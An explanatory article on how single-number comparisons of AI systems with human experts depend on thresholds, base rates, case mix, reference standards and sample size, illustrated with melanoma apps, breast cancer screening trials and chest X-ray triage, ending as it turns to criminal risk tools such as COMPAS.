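# Comparing AI with human experts on a single number

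## What a comparison of AI with experts measures

Researchers who compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system with human experts usually give both the same cases and mark the answers against a key. The cases may be photographs of moles, X-rays, the records of people charged with a crime, bar exam questions or problems from a virology laboratory. Reports tend to reduce the result to one figure, such as the share of cancers found or a percentile on an exam.

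A single number comparing AI with experts depends partly on how good the system is and partly on how the researchers set up and scored the test. This is easiest to see in medical tests with a yes-or-no answer, because statisticians have long had exact terms for the ways such a test can be right or wrong. Most of these terms also apply in other fields.

### The two-by-two table

Papachristou, Söderholm, Pallon and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support*, tested a phone app for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at 36 primary care centres in Sweden. Doctors used the app, Dermalyser, to photograph skin lesions that had raised some suspicion, taking each picture through a magnifying lens. The app computed a number between 0 and 1 for each picture, then displayed either a message that there was evidence of melanoma or a message that there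 was none. Of the 253 lesions, 21 proved to be melanomas. OncLive's news report for cancer specialists, *AI Support Tool Demonstrates Detection Utility for Melanoma at Primary Care Practices*, gives enough of the counts to sort the lesions into four groups, according to which message the app displayed and whether the lesion was a melanoma.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App: evidence of melanoma | 20 (true positives) | 92 (false positives, or false alarms) | 112 |
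| App: no evidence | 1 (false negative, or missed case) | 140 (true negatives) | 141 |
| Total | 21 | 232 | 253 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Here the shares are of lesions, not people. The app flagged 20 of 21 melanomas, a sensitivity of 95%, and cleared 140 of the 232 other lesions, a specificity of 60%. Each calculation uses one column of the table, so sensitivity depends only on the melanomas and specificity only on the other lesions.

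The positive predictive value, read along the top row, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 20 of 112, or 18%. A patient with a positive result needs this figure. The negative predictive value, read along the bottom row, is the share of people not flagged who don't have the condition, here 140 of 141, or 99%. The base rate, also called prevalence, is how common the condition is in the group tested, here 21 of 253, or 8%. All of these figures depend on a reference standard, which is whatever the researchers take as the right answer. The Swedish team used the final diagnosis in each patient's medical record.

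Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, counting both kinds of error equally. The Swedish app classified 160 of 253 lesions correctly, or 63%. Accuracy is the most familiar measure, but a poor one when the condition is rare. A doctor who declared all 253 lesions harmless would have been right 232 times, or 92%, and missed every melanoma. The SkinScan app did the same in a small study reviewed by Freeman (2020) in *Algorithm based smartphone apps for assessment of the risk of skin cancer*, where it found none of the five melanomas among 15 lesions and raised no false alarms. Its sensitivity was 0% and its specificity 100%. Its accuracy was 67%, slightly higher than that of the Swedish app, which found 20 of 21 melanomas.

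### Thresholds

Most systems of this kind compute a score and output yes if it is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. At the lowest threshold, the system outputs yes for everything, which guarantees 100% sensitivity without any skill, so a high sensitivity reported alone is not evidence of ability.

Some devices on the market operate close to that extreme. DermaSensor is a handheld instrument that analyses how light scatters in the skin, and US regulators authorized it in 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists. Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues tested it on 150 lesions that patients themselves had worried about, 22 of which were cancers, in *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device* (2025). At its normal setting, the device flagged 138 lesions, including all 22 cancers, and cleared only 12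 of the 128 harmless ones. Cancers made up 16% of the flagged lesions and 15% of all the lesions, so a flag was almost useless to the doctor, although the 12 patients whom the device cleared could take some comfort from the result. When the researchers reanalysed the same results, counting only scores of 7 to 10 as positive, sensitivity fell from 100% to 86%, with one of the three melanomas missed, and specificity rose from 9% to 67%.

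The larger trial behind the US authorization also found high sensitivity and low specificity, at 95.5% and 20.7% across 1,579 lesions, 224 of them cancers (HCPLive, 2025). The manufacturer, DermaSensor, put "96% Sensitivity" in the headline of its announcement and left specificity out of it. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) compares the device's sensitivity with the 83% that primary care doctors achieved, but that gap is hard to interpret without the doctors' false alarm rate. A low threshold can still be the right choice where a missed cancer is far worse than a needless referral. However, according to the same paper, an earlier device, MelaFind, left the market partly because a specificity of about 10% led to unnecessary biopsies.

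### Why a person is a point and a system is a curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is the standard way to show every threshold at once. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate, which is 100% minus specificity, on the horizontal axis. Each threshold gives one point, and the points form a curve from the bottom left corner, where the system flags no cases, to the top right corner, where it flags every case. Guessing produces a straight diagonal between those corners. The better the system, the more the curve bows towards the top left.

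The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole graph in one number, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. AUC thus measures how well a system ranks cases. A clinic also has to set a threshold, and the AUC carries no information about where it has been set.

A doctor who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one false alarm rate, and is therefore a single point on the graph. A doctor who gives graded scores can have a curve. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) includes such a curve for one radiologist reading mammograms, with an AUC of 0.934. But many clinical decisions are yes or no. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object that making doctors use an unfamiliar 100-point scale for these decisions doesn't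 reproduce how they work.

Comparing a doctor's point with a system's curve requires choosing a point on the curve. The usual method is to adjust the system's threshold until its specificity equals the doctor's and then compare sensitivities, or to match sensitivities and compare specificities. If the doctor's point lies below the curve, the system has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the doctor at some threshold.

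This works for one doctor. Groups are harder, because the obvious method, averaging the doctors' sensitivities and specificities, makes them look worse than they are. Suppose two dermatologists are equally skilled, but one is cautious (95% sensitivity, 60% specificity) and the other strict (60% sensitivity, 95% specificity). Their average is 77.5% on both measures. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, an equally skilled doctor halfway between them would reach about 83% on both. The average is lower because the two doctors are on the same ROC curve, which bows outwards, so the midpoint between them falls inside it.

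Oakden-Rayner and Palmer showed how much averaging experts can matter by reanalysing a heavily cited study of skin cancer, in which Esteva and colleagues compared an AI model with 22 dermatologists. The average dermatologist, plotted as a point, fell inside the model's curve, yet only 4 of the 22 were worse than that "average". When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary curve through all 22 points, using a method for pooling medical studies, the dermatologists' area under the curve was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), against a reported 0.94 for the model. This correction is also imperfect, because they read the doctors' results off a published graph by eye, and a fitted curve extends into regions where few or no doctors operated. Even so, it shows that the averaged point can't be taken as proof that the model was ahead.

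The same graph helps separate skill from caution when doctors use a device. Ferris, Jaklitsch, Seiverling and colleagues (2025), in *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study*, had 108 primary care doctors judge lesions with and without DermaSensor's output. With it, the doctors referred 91.4% of the cancers, up from 82.0%, while their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. Their AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.762, which suggests that they were also telling cancers from harmless lesions somewhat better. Without the rise in AUC, the other two changes could mean only that the doctors had become more cautious.

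### The melanoma app at two thresholds

Papachristou and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.960 for the Swedish app, "corresponding to a maximum sensitivity and specificity of 95.2% and 84.5%". The messages doctors saw were based on a different threshold, which the investigators had fixed in advance. The following comparison uses the published counts and adds the doctors' ratings of each lesion as either "high" suspicion or "low, but cannot rule out melanoma".

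| Rule for saying yes | Melanomas found (of 21) | False alarms (of 232) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App, threshold fixed in advance | 20 | 92 | 95% | 60% | 18% | 63% |
| App, best-looking threshold | 20 | about 36 | 95% | 84.5% | 36% | 85% |
| Doctors' "high suspicion" | 12 | 39 | 57% | 83% | 24% | 81% |
| Yes to every lesion | 21 | 232 | 100% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
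| No to every lesion | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | none flagged | 92% |

EBSCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification*, a commentary from the editors of a clinical reference service, reports 72 additional biopsies for 8 additional melanomas at the app's high-sensitivity setting. OncLive gives slightly different counts. It reports that the app flagged 74 lesions that the doctors had rated as low suspicion, of which 8 were melanomas and 66 were not. The extra biopsies are hypothetical because, as Karolinska Institutet's *AI-based app can help physicians find skin melanoma* (2024) explains, the doctors decided what to do before they opened the app and were not allowed to let it influence them.

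EBSCO concluded that the app was simply more cautious than the doctors, and that calling it significantly more accurate was misleading. That is a fair reading of the results at the threshold fixed in advance, where the app found more melanomas but raised more than twice as many false alarms. Caution cannot explain the results elsewhere on the curve. At the threshold where the app looked best, it found 8 more melanomas than the doctors' high-suspicion list, with about the same number of false alarms. However, the investigators chose this threshold after they knew the correct diagnoses, which makes any system look better. The threshold they had fixed in advance corresponded to a specificity of 78%, but its specificity in the clinics was 60%.

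The doctors' sensitivity also depends on how their "low suspicion" ratings are counted. They sent all 253 lesions for removal or to a specialist, including those they rated low suspicion, so in practice they missed none of the 21 melanomas. If "low suspicion" counts as a negative, their sensitivity is 57%; if it counts as a positive, their sensitivity is 100% and their specificity is zero. The second pair of figures results from the study design, which included only lesions that worried a doctor.

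Karolinska Institutet announced that the app diagnoses melanoma "with very high precision". The lead author is based there and co-founded the company behind the app. In machine learning, precision means positive predictive value, which was 18% at the threshold the doctors saw. A negative result was more useful, since it was wrong once in 141 times. Three Swedish regions have now put the app into clinical use for a six-month evaluation, according to Vinnova's *Implementation AI to detect melanoma in primary care*, a project page that the Swedish innovation agency last updated in November 2026. The regions will track referral patterns, time to diagnosis and costs, which an AUC does not measure.

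### Base rates

Sensitivity and specificity do not change merely because a condition becomes rarer. The positive predictive value does, and often by a great deal. It follows from the other three quantities:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A hypothetical test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Researchers try it on 1,000 people, 250 of whom are ill. A health service then offers it to 10,000 people, 60 of whom are ill.

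| | 1,000 people, 250 ill | 10,000 people, 60 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 225 | 54 |
| Healthy and flagged | 75 | 994 |
| Ill and cleared | 25 | 6 |
| Healthy and cleared | 675 | 8,946 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | about 5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In the research setting three flags in four are right, and in the health service about one in twenty is. The test performs equally well in both. It flags ill people nine times as often as healthy people, so a flag multiplies the odds of illness by nine. The odds rise from 1:3 to 3:1 in the research setting, and from about 1:166 to about 1:18 in the health service. In the health service, the test still narrows 10,000 people down to 1,048 for a closer look, though it misses six who are ill. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the closer look costs and how much harm it does.

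The developers of the Swedish app warned that using such an app on all of a patient's skin lesions could produce "an unmanageable number of false-positive results", according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that a Dutch trial of another app, SkinVision, randomly assigned about 19,000 insured adults to a year's free access or to none. The two groups did not differ significantly in skin cancer diagnoses (2.66% with the app, 2.27% without), but more people in the app group saw a doctor about harmless lesions (3.9% against 2.6%). The lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee, cautioned that cancers were few and that volunteers in the control group may have been unusually quick to have their skin checked, which would hide a benefit.

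### Cases, answer keys and comparison groups

An enriched test set has a much larger share of positive cases than occurs in practice. Researchers have good reason to build one, since a realistic sample may contain too few cancers to measure sensitivity. HealthDay's *AI-Based Medical Device Has High Accuracy for Skin Cancer* describes a set in which 513 of 992 lesions were malignant. The system, DERM+, found nearly all the cancers and cleared 24.4% of the harmless lesions.

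That low specificity partly reflects the case mix, the blend of easy, hard, typical and unusual cases in a test set. All the harmless lesions behind the figure had looked suspicious enough to a doctor to be biopsied, and a system tested only on such lesions can look worse than it would in everyday use. Specificity also depends on the type of harmless lesion. At the stricter threshold in the study by Jaklitsch and colleagues, DermaSensor gave a negative result for 27 of 34 ordinary moles but only 4 of 15 actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage. Base rate and case mix tend to change together when a test moves from a specialist clinic to the general public, so its performance there is hard to predict from arithmetic alone.

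The reference standard can change a result just as much. Jaklitsch and colleagues found that 16% of DermaSensor's 138 flags were right when checked against laboratory analysis and final diagnoses, but 46% were right when checked against the dermatologist's decision to take a biopsy. In the Swedish study, dermatologists declared 119 of the 253 lesions benign without a biopsy. If one of those had been an early melanoma and the app had flagged it, the study would have counted the correct flag as a false alarm.

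Researchers must also decide how to turn answers into a score. In a well-known comparison of an AI model, CheXNet, with four radiologists on pneumonia, the team first reported average sensitivity and specificity, then made F1 the main measure in a later revision. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and does not count correctly cleared patients. Free-text answers leave more room for judgement because they require a rubric, a list of rules graders use to turn prose into points.

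The human baseline is the human score an AI is compared with, along with who the people were and what they were allowed to use. DermaSensor's 95.5% sensitivity is 12.5 points above the 83% of primary care doctors, but only 5.5 points above the 90% that Venkatesh and colleagues give for dermatologists. The label "dermatologist" also covers a wide range of experience. In one study that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer re-examined, 48 of the 301 readers had less than a year's experience and 15 had more than ten years.

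Small samples make both the AI's results and the experts' results uncertain. For 20 melanomas found out of 21, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to almost 100%. The number of experts also affects the uncertainty, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found that the usual calculations ignore it. The CheXNet team reported that its model was significantly better than the radiologists. With four radiologists and roughly 60 cases of pneumonia, the re-analysis gave the radiologists an area of 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83. The model's area of 0.77 is well inside that interval.

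Any such headline figure therefore depends on at least six choices: the threshold, the base rate in the test set, the case mix, the scoring rule with its answer key, the comparison group and the sample size. Researchers can get a different figure from the same system by changing any one of them.

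## Breast cancer screening and the choice of threshold

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually every one to three years. A radiologist who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for further tests. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram and a discussion or a panel settles disagreements. US clinics mostly use one reader. Readers find cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 women they screen, so even a small change in specificity affects many more women than a large change in sensitivity.

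Programmes learn what their readers missed mainly from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round.

### From a reader study to a randomised trial

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) described a Google system as "capable of surpassing human experts in breast cancer prediction". They ran it on old mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US, and compared its output with the decisions radiologists had made at the time. The UK set resembled an ordinary screening population, while the US set had a higher proportion of cancers than such a population would. They used medical records from the following two to three years to determine which women had cancer.

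The system's false positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 5.7 percentage points in the US and 1.2 points in the UK, and its false negative rate was lower by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The UK figures compare it with the first of the two readers. Against the two readers' joint decision, it was only non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on separate data, and both error rates were lower, so a more cautious threshold can't explain the result. But the study was retrospective. If the system flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody called her back to check, and the flag counted as correct only if a cancer was found later.

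In a laboratory comparison in the same paper, six US radiologists read 500 of the American mammograms, about a quarter of them from women with cancer. The system's AUC exceeded their average by 0.115. This is the more dramatic result but the weaker evidence, because there were only six readers, they knew that no patient depended on their answers, and they saw far more cancers than they would in a normal working day.

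There is some evidence that such a set changes how radiologists read. Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues (2023), in *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology*, compared 204 radiologists from 11 countries with eight commercial AI models. On mammograms, the AI reached an AUC of 0.89, general radiologists 0.94 and breast specialists 0.96. The specialists' specificity was slightly reduced, which the researchers put down to the unusual proportion of abnormal cases and the specialists' alertness to cancer. That is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the same readers an ordinary mix. The study also used the median rating of many radiologists for each case, which cancels out individual slips, so its human scores describe a panel and not a typical doctor. (The AI scores were averages over several models.)

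The stronger test of AI in screening is MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. It used a commercial system, not Google's. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers on the images.

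*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results, adding the interval cancers. The table combines both papers. False alarms are recalls minus cancers found at screening, and the interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000.

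| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers than those without it and raised 7 more false alarms, in groups of almost the same size. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. Most of that reduction follows from the design. If the AI sends a tenth of the mammograms to two readers and the rest to one, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

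The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. It did not establish a reduction, although AusDoc announced one. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptive findings.

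The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it should also be interpreted with care. Screening detected 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without (see table). Random assignment should have produced groups with about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more, most likely because AI support helped find some cancers that were missed in the other group and would be found there at a later screening round or perhaps never. Measured sensitivity rises by the same amount whether an extra detection is a dangerous cancer found two years earlier, which is a large benefit, or a cancer that would never have caused harm, which is overdiagnosis.

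MASAI confirmed an important part of the early promise. In a real programme, radiologists using AI found more cancers with no loss of specificity and far less reading. The trial did not test AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said in a statement carried by AJMC that the results do not support replacing health professionals but may justify using AI to relieve the pressure on them.

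### One summary figure, nine thresholds

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 26 eligible studies. Nine gave enough detail to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of AI working alone. These nine covered 5,550 cancers, and their pooled sensitivity was 73.3% (95% confidence interval 64.5% to 80.6%) at a specificity of 92.4% (86.8% to 95.8%).

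AI's sensitivity of 73.3% is close to the 73.8% that Swedish radiologists achieved by double reading, but the results are not equivalent because the specificities differ. At a specificity of 92.4%, AI raises about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, while the Swedish radiologists raised about 15. The studies also followed the women for different lengths of time, so they differ in which missed cancers they counted.

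Another problem with the pooled figure is that the nine studies set their thresholds by three different rules. Three adjusted the AI until its specificity matched a human reader's. Four used a cut-off recommended by the manufacturer or built into the model. The other two chose the threshold that gave the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on their own test results. The review describes the summary as an average of nine different questions. Its statistics support that description, since studies with higher sensitivity tended to have lower specificity (a correlation of −0.75), as happens when researchers choose different points on similar curves.

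Setting the AI's threshold to match a human reader's specificity shows which of them finds more cancers for the same number of false alarms. Using the manufacturer's cut-off shows what results a hospital would get if it installed the product unchanged. Choosing the threshold that scores best on the test data shows neither of these things, and it inflates the AI's figures.

The inflation comes from chance. In every test set, a few cancers happen to have high scores or a few healthy women happen to have low ones, which improves the results at some thresholds. Searching for the best result tends to select those thresholds. The published sensitivity and specificity therefore include chance effects that will not recur in the next group of women.

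Choosing the threshold on the same cases used to report the results can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system gives every mammogram a random score, so its true Youden index is zero at every threshold. A researcher tests it on 20 women with cancer and 80 without, tries every threshold and reports the highest index. On average, that index will be about 0.15, equivalent to a sensitivity of 60% with a specificity of 55%. With 200 women with cancer and 800 without, it drops to about 0.05, so the problem is worst in small studies. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and reporting the results on another.

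Arzamasov and colleagues used the Youden index on their test data to choose thresholds for both the radiologists and the AI. The radiologists had rated each case on a five-point scale, which allows only a few thresholds, while the AI scores ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The AI therefore had more chances to get a threshold that fit the test data by luck. The radiologists still did better on mammography, and this conclusion is stronger because the bias favoured the AI.

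AUC does not require choosing a threshold, but it varied too much between studies to show whether AI or radiologists were better. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations and obtained an AUC of 0.890. They estimated that the AUC in a new programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960. Enriched test sets did not explain the spread, since the AUC was 0.891 in those sets and 0.889 in ordinary screening populations. Studies that compared AI with radiologists on the same women also disagreed about which was better. AI scored 0.83 and radiologists 0.93 in an Australian cohort, while AI scored 0.80 and radiologists 0.74 in a Korean one.

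The review's closest thing to a trial of AI without a radiologist is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI and two radiologists assessed the same women. AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard double reading (interval 0.93 to 1.04), which is much better than the pooled sensitivity would suggest. However, this result comes from one system in one setting, and no study in the review proposes AI as the only reader.

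### Cancers that radiologists had missed

Another common way to present AI is to run it on the earlier mammograms of women later found to have cancer. Among the results Ciurescu and colleagues list, AI flagged 41.2% of the interval cancers in the UK ARIES study, and 44.6% in the Norwegian programme at a threshold that flagged a tenth of all examinations. Hall (2025), in a trade report on a study of 42,100 women, also led with the cancers that radiologists had missed and AI had detected.

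Radiologists had to score zero on this set, because a cancer enters it only if the screening readers cleared the woman. AI's 40% therefore doesn't by itself show that AI finds more cancers than radiologists do. Any system that sometimes flags a mammogram will beat them on this set, including one that flags at random. Conversely, if a researcher collected the cancers that AI missed and radiologists found, AI would score zero.

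These figures need to be compared with the share of all women flagged. A system that flags 10% of mammograms at random will flag about 10% of interval cancers. The Norwegian result was more than four times that, which shows that the AI detected real signs of cancer on images that two people had judged clear. The yield also depends on the threshold. In a Swedish series of 429 interval cancers described in the same review, AI could have reduced the interval cancer rate by an estimated 19.3% at a threshold that recalled 10% of women, but by 11.2% at one that recalled 4%.

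In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's updated system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services in the UK's National Health Service. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round.

| Cancers counted | Number | Share flagged by AI |
|---|---|---|
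| Found by the readers at that screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Interval cancers | 336 | 25.0% |
| Found at the next screening round | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The table shows how strongly the reference standard affects a reported sensitivity. The same system at the same threshold has a sensitivity of 91% if only the cancers found at that screening count, and 54% if later ones count too. With later cancers included, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. The AI missed about 76 of the 876 cancers that readers had found, so replacing either with the other would mean missing some cancers.

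Kelly and colleagues did count false alarms. The AI would have recalled 6.5% of the women against 5.5% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3% against 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the AI would have flagged about 1.8 more cancers and raised about 9 more false alarms, or roughly 5 for each additional cancer. The researchers say they chose thresholds that favoured sensitivity, and the figures reflect this. For women attending for the first time, however, the AI did better on both measures, which a looser threshold cannot produce. It recalled 7.1% of them against the first reader's 11.8% and flagged slightly more cancers, though the difference in cancers could be due to chance.

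In all studies of this kind, a flag on an old mammogram is not the same as a diagnosis. The AI marked the exact spot in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, and a woman recalled for the wrong spot might have been reassured and sent home.

Some programmes have a practical interest in missed cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a French study in which AI reread mammograms that the programme had already classified as normal or benign. The human score is again zero by construction, but the purpose is to find cancers that readers missed, rather than to compare the readers with AI. The relevant figures are the additional cancers found and the additional women recalled.

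### Comparing at the same specificity

A worked example shows how a weaker reader can appear to be the better one. Suppose a reader's suspicion scores follow a bell curve for women with cancer and another of the same width for women without it, and the cancer curve peaks at a higher score. The distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, called the separation, measures how well the reader tells the groups apart, whatever the threshold.

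A programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. The radiologist has a separation of 2.0, or an AUC of 0.92, and recalls women at a specificity of 95%. The AI has a separation of 1.8, or an AUC of 0.90, and its manufacturer has set its specificity at 85%.

The radiologist's threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average score for healthy women, because 95% of a bell curve lies below that point. The average for women with cancer is 2.0, which is 0.355 above the threshold, so 64% of them score above it. With a sensitivity of 64%, the radiologist finds 38 of the 60 cancers, and 5% of the 9,940 healthy women, or 497, get false alarms. The other rows are calculated the same way.

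| Reader | Separation | Specificity | Cancers found (of 60) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 2.0 | 95% | 38 | 497 |
| AI, as sold | 1.8 | 85% | 47 | 1,491 |
| AI, matched to the radiologist | 1.8 | 95% | 34 | 497 |
| Radiologist, matched to the AI | 2.0 | 85% | 50 | 1,491 |

At equal specificity, the radiologist found more cancers than the AI, by 38 to 34 at the strict setting and by 50 to 47 at the loose one. A press release could still truthfully announce that the AI found 47 cancers and the radiologist 38, but the AI's apparent lead would come entirely from comparing its results at the loose setting with the radiologist's at the strict one.

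Comparing sensitivities alone can also lead someone to reject a good system. An AI with a separation of 2.2 is better than this radiologist and would find 43 cancers at the radiologist's specificity. At a specificity of 98%, it finds only 33, with 199 false alarms.

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, and the example leaves out some practical differences. A programme can change an AI's threshold instantly, while persuading radiologists to recall more women takes training and may not work as intended. AI readings also take little of anyone's time. A hospital might reasonably choose the weaker reader for these reasons, but it should know that it is choosing the weaker one.

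### How many false alarms is a cancer worth?

Matching specificities shows who is better at telling the groups apart. It does not show which threshold a programme should use, since that depends on how bad each kind of error is. Net benefit is a measure that includes this judgement:

net benefit = (cancers found − w × false alarms) ÷ number of women screened

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding one more cancer. If a programme would accept at most 50 false alarms to find one more cancer, then w is 1/50. The weight can also be calculated from the lowest risk of cancer at which recalling a woman is worthwhile. If that risk is p, then w = p ÷ (1 − p).

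In the example, moving from the radiologist to the AI as sold adds 994 false alarms and finds 8.3 more cancers before rounding (46.6 against 38.3), or about 119 false alarms for each extra cancer. The AI's looser setting therefore has the higher net benefit only if finding one more cancer outweighs that many false alarms, which means being willing to recall women whose risk of cancer is just under 1%.

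The next table gives the net benefit for two possible weights, multiplied by 10,000 so that the unit is one cancer found.

| Reader | One cancer worth 50 false alarms | One cancer worth 200 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist at 95% specificity | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| AI at 85% | 16.8 | 39.2 |
| AI at 95% | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Radiologist at 85% | 20.1 | 42.5 |

If a screening programme considers finding one more cancer worth 50 false alarms, it should keep the radiologist at the strict setting. If it considers a cancer worth 200, the AI at its sold setting does better than that radiologist, but a radiologist who recalled women as readily as the AI would do better than both. Whatever value the programme chooses, the AI is never the best of the four combinations of reader and setting, because at either specificity the radiologist finds more cancers with the same number of false alarms.

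The real comparisons look more favourable to AI than this invented one. In the UK study by Kelly and colleagues, there were about 5 additional false alarms for each additional cancer found, so the AI has the higher net benefit for anyone who would accept more than 5. In MASAI there was about one additional false alarm for every 11 additional cancers, which hardly anyone would refuse. Both calculations treat all cancers as equally worth finding. If some of the additional ones would never have caused symptoms, finding them led to treatment without benefit, and the true harm per useful detection is higher. Ciurescu and colleagues regard the balance between lives saved and overdiagnosis as an open question that requires longer follow-up of the trials.

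### Why a threshold does not travel well

Even a carefully chosen threshold may be wrong for another clinic. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system on new mammograms at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it influence care, using a threshold set from older data. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After an adjustment, its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the AUC did not show the problem. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. In the retrospective data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

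Ciurescu and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a UK regional programme. The recall rate was 48.3% at the manufacturer's threshold and fell to 13.0% after local adjustment. A software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled the recall rate.

Patients within one hospital can differ enough to need separate thresholds. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system that checks chest X-rays for four kinds of abnormality. They estimated its sensitivity on an enriched set of 563 images, then counted how often it would raise an alert among 15,786 routine images from a Munich university hospital. They lowered the threshold until each additional percentage point of sensitivity raised the alert rate by more than one percentage point.

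For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the rule gave a threshold of 0.009 for outpatients and 0.033 for inpatients. The developer's default was 0.145 for everyone. A radiologist read 400 of the routine images as a check.

| Pleural effusion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of X-rays with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, default threshold | 46.8% | 98.0% | 10.6% |
| Outpatients, own threshold | 87.2% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
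| Inpatients, default threshold | 76.3% | 88.8% | 40.6% |
| Inpatients, own threshold | 93.5% | 66.4% | 59.1% |

At the default threshold, the system found three quarters of the effusions in inpatients but fewer than half of those in outpatients, so a single published sensitivity would have been wrong for at least one group. Whether it was better to raise or lower the threshold also depended on the abnormality. When Rudolph and colleagues raised it for lung nodules in inpatients, sensitivity stayed at 90.9% and specificity rose from 68.3% to 82.0%, although only about 11 of the 200 inpatients checked had a nodule.

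The stopping rule includes an unstated judgement about harm. About 23.5% of the outpatients had an effusion, so one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to about a quarter as many patients as one percentage point of alerts. At the stopping point, each additional effusion found among outpatients comes with about three more false alarms. Among inpatients, 46.5% of whom had an effusion, it comes with about one. A hospital that adopted the rule would be accepting these trade-offs, and it might well prefer others.

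## Predicting reoffending when few people reoffend

Many US courts use risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Judges can consult the estimates when deciding on bail, sentencing or parole. One of the best-known tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called equivant. It gives each defendant several scores from 1 to 10, including one for any new offence and one for violent offences. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The company publishes little about its method, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, which is much simpler than most of what people now call AI.

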